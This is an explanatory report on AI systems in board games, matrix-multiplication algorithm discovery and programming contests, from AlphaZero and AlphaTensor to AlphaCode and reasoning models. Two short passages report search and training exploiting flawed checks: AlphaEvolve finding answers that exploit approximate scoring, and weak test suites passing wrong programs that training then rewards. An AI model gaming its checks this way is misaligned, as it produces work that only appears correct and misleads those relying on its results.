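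For the 2018 paper, AlphaZero played a thousand new games against Stockfish, with three hours per side and 15 extra seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer championship. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a newer version of Stockfish, against one with a strong opening library, and from the opening positions used in the championship. AlphaZero clearly won all these matches.

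The objections may still have been partly right. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo points, to 57% in the thousand-game match, a lead of about 50. Stockfish's better conditions may explain only part of that drop, because longer thinking time also tends to produce more draws.

Hardware is harder to equalise. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and can't use the chips that AlphaZero needs, so no machine would be fair to both. The best evidence in the 2018 paper comes from games with unequal thinking time. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

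### How MuZero searched without the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position a move would lead to. Outside board games, a program often has no exact rules to use. Programs that played Atari video games well did not look ahead, and similar methods were weak at chess and Go. Hassabis predicted in Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero could eventually learn a game's rules too, but that this would "extend the learning time a lot".

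MuZero learns a model of the game along with its policy and value. Schrittwieser and colleagues built it from three functions, which they trained together:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The board or the recent screens of a video game | A hidden state, which is a set of numbers |
| Dynamics | A hidden state and a possible move | The next hidden state and the immediate reward |
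| Prediction | A hidden state | Move probabilities and a value |

MuZero's search applies the representation function once, to the current position, and then uses the dynamics function wherever AlphaZero would use the rules. In noughts and crosses, AlphaZero's search would consider the reply "O takes square 7" by putting an O on that square, while MuZero's would put the hidden state and the move into the dynamics function and get a new set of numbers.

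To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs its model forward through the moves the players made. At each step it compares the predicted reward, value and move probabilities with the actual reward, the later result and the probabilities from the search. The hidden state does not have to resemble a board, and it can leave out any detail that does not affect these predictions, such as the background of a video game.

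MuZero lacked the rules only during its search. The real games still followed them, and the game software supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result. MuZero therefore suits problems where a program can't calculate the consequences of its actions in advance but can practise a great deal, far more than a person does when learning a new board game.

### Board games after AlphaZero

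Stockfish is now much stronger than the version AlphaZero beat. Version 12, released in September 2020, added a small neural network that evaluates positions, and the developers later removed the hand-written evaluation formula. The network is fast on an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again. Part of its training data comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and has won most of the main computer championships since. This suggests that Stockfish lost to AlphaZero more because of how it judged positions than because of how it searched.

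Games with hidden information need a different kind of training. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat its own latest version will cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. It instead has to learn a mixture of moves that no opponent can exploit, and the value of a move depends on how often the program would play it. Programs had already beaten top poker players when DeepMind took on Stratego, a war game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. In 2022 its program DeepNash reached expert level through self-play, without search during games. In November 2025 an academic team presented Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, used search during play and was clearly stronger than the best humans.

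Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models in August 2025, and they played much worse than specialised programs. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4, in games full of amateur mistakes. The result is more than a year old and probably understates what current models can do, especially if they can write and run their own search programs.

### ARC-AGI-3: finding the rules during play

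In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules. The player receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people need when they first see the game. A system scores 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

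The foundation now reports results on two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
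| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The March score is from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, and the May score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both November scores on the standard setup are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without stating the setup, but its scores for OpenAI's and Google's latest models match those models' adapter results.

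OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) criticised the company for relying on the 99.9% score. Comparing that score with July's 7.8% does mix two setups, but the best score on the standard setup alone rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, so the adapter can't account for most of the improvement.

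Earlier models already had some of the ability, but developers had not yet found out how to use it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the gain to keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. The same month, Zeng and colleagues presented software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this software and 95% with it. The 95% is somewhat inflated because the team reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but this is unlikely to explain an 82-point difference.

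GPT-6 Astra did similar things with less prompting. On the standard setup, it recorded objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a path-finding program for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. With the provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

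Smaller systems can also work out a game's rules by playing it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard using an openly available language model on a single graphics processor, without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Its weights don't change during the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in those files and its current context.

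Like MuZero, these systems build a model of the game and plan with it. MuZero needed long training on each game and stored its model in numbers that people can't easily read, while the language models write theirs as notes or code during a single playthrough. They can do this because they already know about mazes, keys, enemies and programming from human text, so their success does not extend AlphaGo Zero's result about learning from nothing. The games also make guesses easy to test, because each has a definite goal and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize cites these limits as a reason a perfect score would not amount to general intelligence.

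## How have machines found faster ways to multiply matrices?

In 2022 DeepMind applied the method behind AlphaZero to matrix multiplication and found ways to do it with fewer multiplications than before. Within days, two mathematicians beat one of its records with a simple random search. Language models have produced the most important results since then. In November 2026 OpenAI settled the main theoretical question in the subject, which is how fast the number of operations has to grow as the matrices get larger.

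A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices comes from a row of the first and a column of the second. You multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results. Most of the calculation in neural networks is matrix multiplication.

### Strassen's seven products

For matrices with two rows and two columns, the usual method is

```
| a  b |     | e  f |     | ae + bg   af + bh |
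| c  d |  ×  | g  h |  =  | ce + dg   cf + dh |
```

The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) writes out the seven products. The last column below gives their values when the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

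| Product | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| p₂ | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₃ | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₄ | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₅ | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₆ | (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |
| p₇ | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

- Top left: p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19
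- Top right: p₁ + p₂ = −2 + 24 = 22
- Bottom left: p₃ + p₄ = 35 + 8 = 43
- Bottom right: p₅ + p₁ − p₃ + p₇ = 65 − 2 − 35 + 22 = 50

In the top right entry, for example, the unwanted terms cancel: a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af + bh.

Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worth using on single numbers. It is useful for larger matrices because a, b, c and the other entries can themselves be matrices. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 512 × 512 blocks. The method multiplies two such matrices with seven block multiplications, does each of those with seven smaller ones, and so on. After ten halvings the blocks are single numbers, and the method has used 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for the usual method.

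Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight in the usual method and by seven in Strassen's. For n × n matrices, the work therefore grows as n³ in the usual method, since 2³ = 8, and as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, in Strassen's. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) explains that the additions do not affect the exponent, because the smaller multiplications dominate the work. The additions still matter at moderate sizes. If you count every operation and keep halving the matrices down to single numbers, Strassen's method is slower than the usual one at 512 × 512 and faster at 1,024 × 1,024.

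Two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω arithmetic operations, where ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is the smallest power that any method can reach, up to an arbitrarily small margin. It is at least 2, because the product has n² entries. Strassen showed that it is at most 2.81.

### Turning an algorithm into a sum of tensors

A computer can search for methods like Strassen's more easily if each one is written as an arrangement of numbers. A tensor here is a three-dimensional block of numbers. The tensor for 2 × 2 multiplication has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry of the first matrix, an entry of the second and an entry of the answer. A cell contains 1 if the product of the first two entries is part of the third, and 0 otherwise. Eight cells contain 1, including the one for a, f and the top right entry, because af is part of that entry.

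A simple tensor comes from three lists of numbers, and each cell is the product of one number from each list. Each multiplication in an algorithm gives one simple tensor. For p₁ = a(f − h), the first list selects a, the second selects f with weight 1 and h with weight −1, and the third selects the top right and bottom right entries, where the algorithm adds p₁. This tensor has four nonzero cells, and only one of them belongs in the target. The tensors from the other six multiplications cancel the remaining three.

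An algorithm is correct if its simple tensors add up to the target. For 2 × 2 matrices, the usual method uses eight simple tensors, one for each 1 in the target, and Strassen's uses seven. The tensor rank, the smallest number of simple tensors that add up to the target, is 7 in this case.

The tensor for 4 × 4 matrices has 16 × 16 × 16 cells, and 64 of them contain 1. Applying Strassen's method to 2 × 2 blocks, and again inside each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49 products. For more than fifty years nobody found a method with 48, which would also be better than Strassen's at every larger size because a program could use it recursively.

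### AlphaTensor's game

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a single-player game. The board is the target tensor. On each move, the player chooses a simple tensor and subtracts it from the board. The game ends when every cell is zero, and the player's moves are then the products of a correct algorithm. The player loses one point per move, so the algorithm with the fewest products scores best. If the player runs out of moves, it loses further points according to how much of the tensor is left.

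AlphaTensor played this game with a neural network and a tree search, as AlphaZero did. The main difficulty was the number of possible moves. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor built its lists from the whole numbers from −2 to 2. For 4 × 4 matrices, the three lists contain 48 numbers in all, so there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, more than 10³³. A typical Go position has about 200. The network could not assign a probability to every move, so it generated a sample of promising ones for the search to examine.

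Practice games alone were also a poor source of training data, because an untrained network almost never solves a puzzle. DeepMind supplemented them with artificial examples, made by adding up a few random simple tensors. Recovering the tensors from their total is hard, but the team already knew them, so it could produce as many solved puzzles as it wanted and train the network to imitate the solutions.

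AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic it did not beat 49 products for this size, but it lowered the count for several others, including from 80 to 76 for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix. When the reward included the measured running time on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found methods that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the commonly used ones. DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) applied the same approach to processor instructions and found shorter routines for sorting short lists.

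### Random walks on flip graphs

AlphaTensor also cut the number of multiplications needed for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. A few days after the announcement, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method that needs 95. Their program starts with a correct algorithm and makes random changes that always keep it correct. It doesn't use a neural network.

Suppose an algorithm adds the product ae to one entry of the answer and af to another. It could instead add a(e + f) to the first entry, add af to the second, and subtract af from the first. The result is the same and there are still two products, but the algorithm is different. Kauers and Moosbauer call this change a flip. If u, v and w are the three lists of a simple tensor, a flip applies to any two tensors that share a list:

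u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v′⊗w′ = u⊗(v + v′)⊗w + u⊗v′⊗(w′ − w)

Sometimes a flip produces two tensors that share two lists. These can merge into one, since u⊗v⊗w + u⊗v⊗w′ = u⊗v⊗(w + w′), which leaves the algorithm with one fewer product. Flips connect algorithms into a network called the flip graph, and the program searches it by random walk for algorithms in which two tensors can merge.

The 95-product method is weak evidence that learning was unnecessary, because Kauers and Moosbauer began their walk from AlphaTensor's own 96-product method. Their later work is better evidence, because random flips starting from the usual 64-product method also reached 47 products for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2. By 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole had restricted the walk to symmetric algorithms and lowered two records that hold in ordinary arithmetic, from 97 to 93 products for 5 × 5 matrices and from 160 to 153 for 6 × 6.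 A learned player was therefore not essential for finding methods of this kind, though AlphaTensor may have encouraged people to try simpler searches by showing that decades-old records could be beaten.

Small neural networks can also help reduce the arithmetic required. For 3 × 3 matrices the record has been 23 products since 1976, so researchers have turned to reducing the number of additions. Stapleton (2025), in *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, trained small networks structurally limited to 23 products, pushed their weights towards −1, 0 and 1, and then simplified the resulting formulas. This reduced the number of additions from 61 to 60, and a run took about five and a half seconds on a laptop.

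### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The systems so far search for the algorithm's numbers directly. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) search for a program that produces the answer, and a language model writes the program. Both repeat the same steps:

1. People supply a starting program and a scoring program that automatically measures how good its output is.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
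3. The model writes a new version.
4. The scoring program runs it, and the system stores the new version with its score.

The language model only has to suggest an improvement occasionally, because the scoring program catches its mistakes. FunSearch may generate a million programs for one problem.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. The problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each direction, so that no three lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. It did not show that 512 is the maximum, so Chen and Jiang overstate the result when they write that it solved the cap set problem. Because the output was a short program and not just a list of points, mathematicians could read it. In related work they noticed a symmetry in one program and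 used it to improve the result further.

AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of code, whereas FunSearch changed one short function at a time. It also uses stronger models and can work with scoring programs that run for hours. For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a program for finding tensors rather than writing out the tensors itself. The program starts from random lists of numbers, adjusts them step by step until the simple tensors they define nearly add up to the target, and then rounds the numbers to get an exact answer. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes.

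| Matrices | Arithmetic | Products | How found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 → 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 → 96 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 96 → 95 | Random flips, 2022 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 80 → 76 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| 6 × 6 | Ordinary | 160 → 153 | Random flips with symmetry, 2025 |
| 4 × 4 | Complex | 49 → 48 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | Complex | 66 → 63 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |

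### How new was the 48-product method?

DeepMind presented the 48-product method for 4 × 4 matrices as the first improvement on Strassen's in this setting in 56 years. The method uses complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, even when the matrices contain only real numbers.

Readers soon pointed out that a method with 48 multiplications had existed since 1968. It comes from Shmuel Winograd and uses the identity

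x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right side takes three multiplications, one more than the left. But x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can calculate them once and use them for every entry in that row or column. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns and 2 for each of the 16 entries, or 48 in all. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

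These methods rely on x₂y₂ being equal to y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. They therefore fail when the entries are blocks, so a program cannot use them recursively. AlphaEvolve's method keeps every product in the right order, so it can be used recursively, and it then gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79, compared with Strassen's 2.81. DeepMind's claim is therefore right for recursive methods outside arithmetic modulo 2, although Dumas and colleagues note that someone else had already announced a similar result.

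Dumas and colleagues also removed the complex numbers. For any invertible matrix V, AB equals (AV)(V⁻¹B), because V and its inverse cancel. Changes like this turn one multiplication algorithm into another with the same number of products but different coefficients. The team found a change that turned AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into ordinary fractions. They did the same for the 63-product method in the table.

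Researchers can also lower the exponent from a small case without reducing the number of products. The 6 × 6 method with 153 products gives an exponent of 2.8075, very slightly worse than Strassen's. Kauers and colleagues noticed that 16 of its products form eight pairs, each of which amounts to a small matrix multiplication. When they regrouped such products into larger blocks at each stage of the recursion, the exponent fell to 2.8019. Their program needs fewer operations than the usual method for matrices of about 1,000 × 1,000 and larger, though they caution that it may not be faster in practice.

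### AlphaEvolve on other mathematical problems

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems before releasing it in 2025. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. For example, it found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere. The previous record was 592.

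Later that year, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner) reported a larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, including ones where it did poorly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answers in most cases and improved on several. In some cases the researchers asked for a program that worked for every size of a problem, and it found a general construction. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve produced a construction, Google's Deep Think wrote a proof that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

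The scoring programs needed care because when one tested a condition only approximately, the search tended to find answers that exploited the approximation. The trial also included only problems for which a computer could score an answer, so the success rate does not apply to mathematics in general. It still shows that one system can be useful in many fields with little preparation, whereas AlphaTensor needed a game designed for its problem.

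### Lower bounds with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

A search can show that a certain number of multiplications is enough, but ruling out a smaller number requires a proof about every possible algorithm. In 2026 mathematicians began to get such proofs from general language models.

The mathematician Yaroslav Shitov used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a simple proof that multiplying a 2 × 2 matrix by a 2 × m matrix takes at least 7m/2 products. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n, 2, m) matrix multiplication* (Yang, 2026) gives a short version. Suppose an algorithm uses r products. The answer has 2m entries, so the lists of r product values that would make every entry zero form a space of r − 2m dimensions. The proof finds m independent lists of this kind, which leaves r − 3m dimensions. It then fits another m-dimensional space into two copies of the remaining space, so m is at most 2(r − 3m), and r must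 be at least 7m/2. A method from 1971 uses exactly this many products, rounded up, so the minimum is known for these sizes.

Yang used GPT-6 to extend the argument and showed that multiplying a 3 × 2 matrix by a 2 × m matrix takes at least (24m + 2)/5 multiplications. Rounded up, this gives 15, 20, 25 and 30 for m from 3 to 6, and known methods achieve all four numbers. The earlier proof for m = 3 was much longer. The new lower bound for multiplying a 4 × 2 matrix by a 2 × 4 matrix is 25 multiplications, and the best known method uses 26.

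### The exponent falls to 9/4

None of the small-case records above changed the best bound on ω. Even 48 products for 4 × 4 matrices give a bound of only 2.79, and mathematicians had already gone below 2.38 in 1990. They used indirect methods that work only for enormous matrices.

| Date | ω is at most | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1979 | 2.78 | Approximate methods |
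| 1981 | 2.52 | Several matrix products at once |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | A stronger laser method |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Refinements of it |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Better optimisation, partly by AlphaEvolve |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | A new way to combine overlapping products |

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces how these ideas led to one another. Arnold Schönhage discovered that computing two unrelated matrix products together can take far fewer multiplications than computing them separately. Multiplying a column of four numbers by a row of four takes 16 multiplications, and multiplying a row of nine by a column of nine takes 9. Together they can be approximated as closely as you like with 17 multiplications instead of 25. Strassen's laser method starts from tensors that take few multiplications to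 compute and contain many matrix products with shared parts. It then discards some of these matrix products until the rest no longer overlap.

The improvement of August 2026 continued this approach. Finding the best way to discard products is a large optimisation problem. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reformulated the problem, designed a new program to solve it and had AlphaEvolve refine the program. These steps lowered the bound by 0.00016. The laser method had little room left for improvement, since a broad class of its variants can't get below 2.3078 with the usual starting tensors.

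OpenAI's models lowered the bound by 0.12 in October, about 750 times as much. Li attributes this to one new idea. In Strassen's starting tensor, the overlapping pieces share some variables, but an index that labels rows in one piece labels columns in another. The pieces don't fit together into one larger matrix product, which is why the laser method discards so many of them. The new idea is a way to combine them anyway, with an overhead that becomes negligible for very large matrices. It gives a bound of 2.322 when applied to the tensor that gave Strassen 2.479 in 1987, which is lower than any bound from the following four decades. It gives 9/4 when applied to tensors for multiplying polynomials.

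The proof is 13 pages long, and OpenAI also published it in Lean. It shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct them, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Mathematicians quickly built on the proof. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs an explicit algorithm with the same exponent, and *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends the bound to every number system in which division works.

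On 24 November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that the result surprised complexity theorists, many of whom had been confident that the answer was 2. Aaronson had also not expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that the number of products is at least a constant times n².

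*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the 111-page argument, which concerns networks of small tensors that test whether all the words in a list are different. If an algorithm beat 9/4, people could use it to shrink these networks repeatedly. A separate part of the proof shows that the networks can't become smaller than a certain size, so no such algorithm exists. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean version of the proof passed two independent checking programs after a complete rebuild.

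AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve needed a score for every candidate, while the models behind the 9/4 results had to find a general argument. The 9/4 results don't make computers faster, because they concern how the work grows for ever larger matrices. They also change little for small matrices, since an exponent of 9/4 rules out only 4 × 4 methods with fewer than 23 products.

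## How did AI systems learn to win programming contests?

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle of competitors in online programming contests by writing up to a million programs for each problem and discarding nearly all of them. OpenAI and other companies then trained language models to reason at length before writing code, using automatic tests to reward attempts that worked. In September 2025, an OpenAI system of this kind solved more problems than any human team at the leading university contest. Some of the best systems of 2026 still write hundreds of programs per problem, but each program is far more likely to be right than one of AlphaCode's.

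### What a contest problem asks for

A contest problem describes a task in words, gives a few example tests and asks for a program that performs the task. A server runs each submission on hidden tests, within limits on time and memory, and reports whether it passed. Contests discourage guessing by penalising wrong submissions or capping their number.

The contest website Codeforces once set a problem called Backspace, which Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, use as an example. You type a string of letters, s, one letter at a time. Instead of typing any letter you may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still there, if there is one. The program has to decide whether you can end up with a second string, t. The problem comes with these example tests:

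| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | Yes |
| ababa | bb | No |
| aaa | aaaa | No |
| aababa | ababa | Yes |

In the first test, pressing Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters leaves "ba".

Trying every combination of typing and deleting would take too long, because a string of n letters has 2ⁿ combinations. The hidden tests include strings of up to 100,000 letters, and the time limit is two seconds. AlphaCode found a fast solution that works backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, the program moves on to the next pair. If they don't, it skips two letters of s, because pressing Backspace instead of typing the last letter also removes the letter before it.

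Problems like this are small, self-contained and easy for a machine to grade, unlike most paid freelance work. The main contests have different rules:

| Contest | Entrants | Format | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Anyone, online | Several problems in two or three hours | Wrong submissions and slow solutions lose points |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals | University teams of three, sharing one computer | 12 problems in five hours (2025) | A program must pass every hidden test |
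| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | School students, individually | Six problems over two five-hour days | Partial credit for subtasks, with up to 50 submissions per problem |

### AlphaCode: a million programs and ten submissions

In February 2022, DeepMind announced AlphaCode in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*. The system combined a language model with a procedure for choosing among the programs the model wrote.

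1. DeepMind pretrained the model on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model learned to predict how a piece of code continues.
2. It then trained the model on about 13,000 past contest problems, along with human submissions and labels that marked each one as right or wrong. On new problems the model always received the label for a right answer, which steered it towards the kind of program that had passed.
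3. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in C++ and half in Python. To make them more varied, it attached random topics and difficulty ratings to the problem.
4. It ran every program on the example tests and discarded the ones that failed, usually more than 99%.
5. A second model wrote new test inputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on these and grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.
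6. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

The fifth step doesn't require anyone to know the right outputs, because it only compares programs with one another. Starting with the largest group worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike.

On problems that it had not seen in training, the best version solved 21% when it wrote a thousand programs per problem and 34% when it wrote a million. Each tenfold increase added only a few percentage points, so improving this way took a lot of computation. Pretraining on GitHub code also roughly doubled the share of problems solved by a smaller version that wrote 100,000 programs per problem, from 10.5% without any pretraining to 21.5%.

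DeepMind also found that the tests in existing collections of problems let many wrong programs pass. The team checked a sample of passing programs by hand and found that between 30% and 62% were wrong, depending on the collection. It added many more tests to its own collection, which reduced the share to 4%, although another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow. The solve rates above are therefore somewhat too high.

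The results on Codeforces don't have this weakness, because the website's own tests decided which programs passed. DeepMind simulated entering ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, AlphaCode placed in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of recently active users. AlphaCode ranks better on the second measure, probably because stronger users enter more contests. No earlier program had come close to the level of ordinary contestants.

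AlphaCode 2, released in December 2023, used much the same procedure with a stronger language model, Google's Gemini Pro. It also used a second copy of Gemini Pro, trained to estimate whether a program was correct, to pick the best program from each of the ten largest groups. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) says that the system solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and estimates that it did better than 85% of entrants.

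AlphaCode 2 generated better candidate programs, so it needed only about a hundred per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million. Google DeepMind changed the model, the training data and the selection procedure together, so how much each change contributed is unknown. The company still considered the system too expensive to run widely and too dependent on being able to filter out bad programs.

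### Rewarding the reasoning that passes the tests

AlphaCode generated programs directly from the problem, while reasoning models write out their reasoning first. Developers train them to do this well with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers the same problem several times and a verifier scores each answer, so nobody has to supply or grade the reasoning. Training then makes the successful answers more likely, along with the reasoning that led to them.

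Suppose a model answers the Backspace problem four times, and only one of its programs passes all the tests. That answer gets a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. The training method then subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each answer's reward.

| Answer | Program | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tries every combination, which is too slow | 0 | −0.25 |
| B | Works backwards, but skips one letter instead of two | 0 | −0.25 |
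| C | Works backwards and skips two letters | 1 | +0.75 |
| D | Has the same idea as C, but crashes when one letter is left | 0 | −0.25 |

In the simplest version of the method, training raises the probability of all the text in answer C, with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of the text in the other three, with a weight of 0.25 each. Subtracting the average makes a success count for more on a hard problem. If three of the four answers had passed, each passing answer would have had a weight of only 0.25. If all four had passed or all four had failed, every weight would have been zero and the problem would not have changed the model.

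The reward also doesn't identify which part of an answer caused the result. Most of the reasoning in D is sound, but training still discourages it. Over many problems, sound reasoning should succeed more often than unsound reasoning, so training should make it more common overall, but this takes many attempts. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at the chipmaker NVIDIA in which each step used 16 answers to each of 64 problems. An answer could be as long as 255,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its only reward was a 1 or a 0.

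This training resembles self-play in that the model produces its own practice material and learns from results instead of human examples. There are also several differences:

- In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay challenging. A collection of contest problems stays the same, and a problem stops being useful once the model always solves it.
- AlphaZero's network learned from a tree search that played better than the network alone. In the method above, the model learns from its own better-than-average answers, without a separate search.
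- AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. A reasoning model has already learned from a great deal of human text and code, and it would almost never earn a reward if it had not.
- The rules of Go always identify the winner correctly, while a test suite can accept a wrong program. Training then rewards the mistake.

Reinforcement learning isn't always the main source of improvement. NVIDIA first trained a small model, Nano-CC, to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This raised its score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 280 out of 600, with one answer per problem. Reinforcement learning then added only 11 points. When NVIDIA skipped imitation, a short run of reinforcement learning raised the score from about 130 to about 149. A longer run might have done more, but imitation clearly takes less computing when a better model exists. A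 company whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model to imitate, so it depends more on reinforcement learning.

### o1, o3 and the 2024 informatics olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system with a hand-designed contest strategy to a later model without one. OpenAI tested its models by simulating Codeforces contests that were held after the models' training data ended.

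| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
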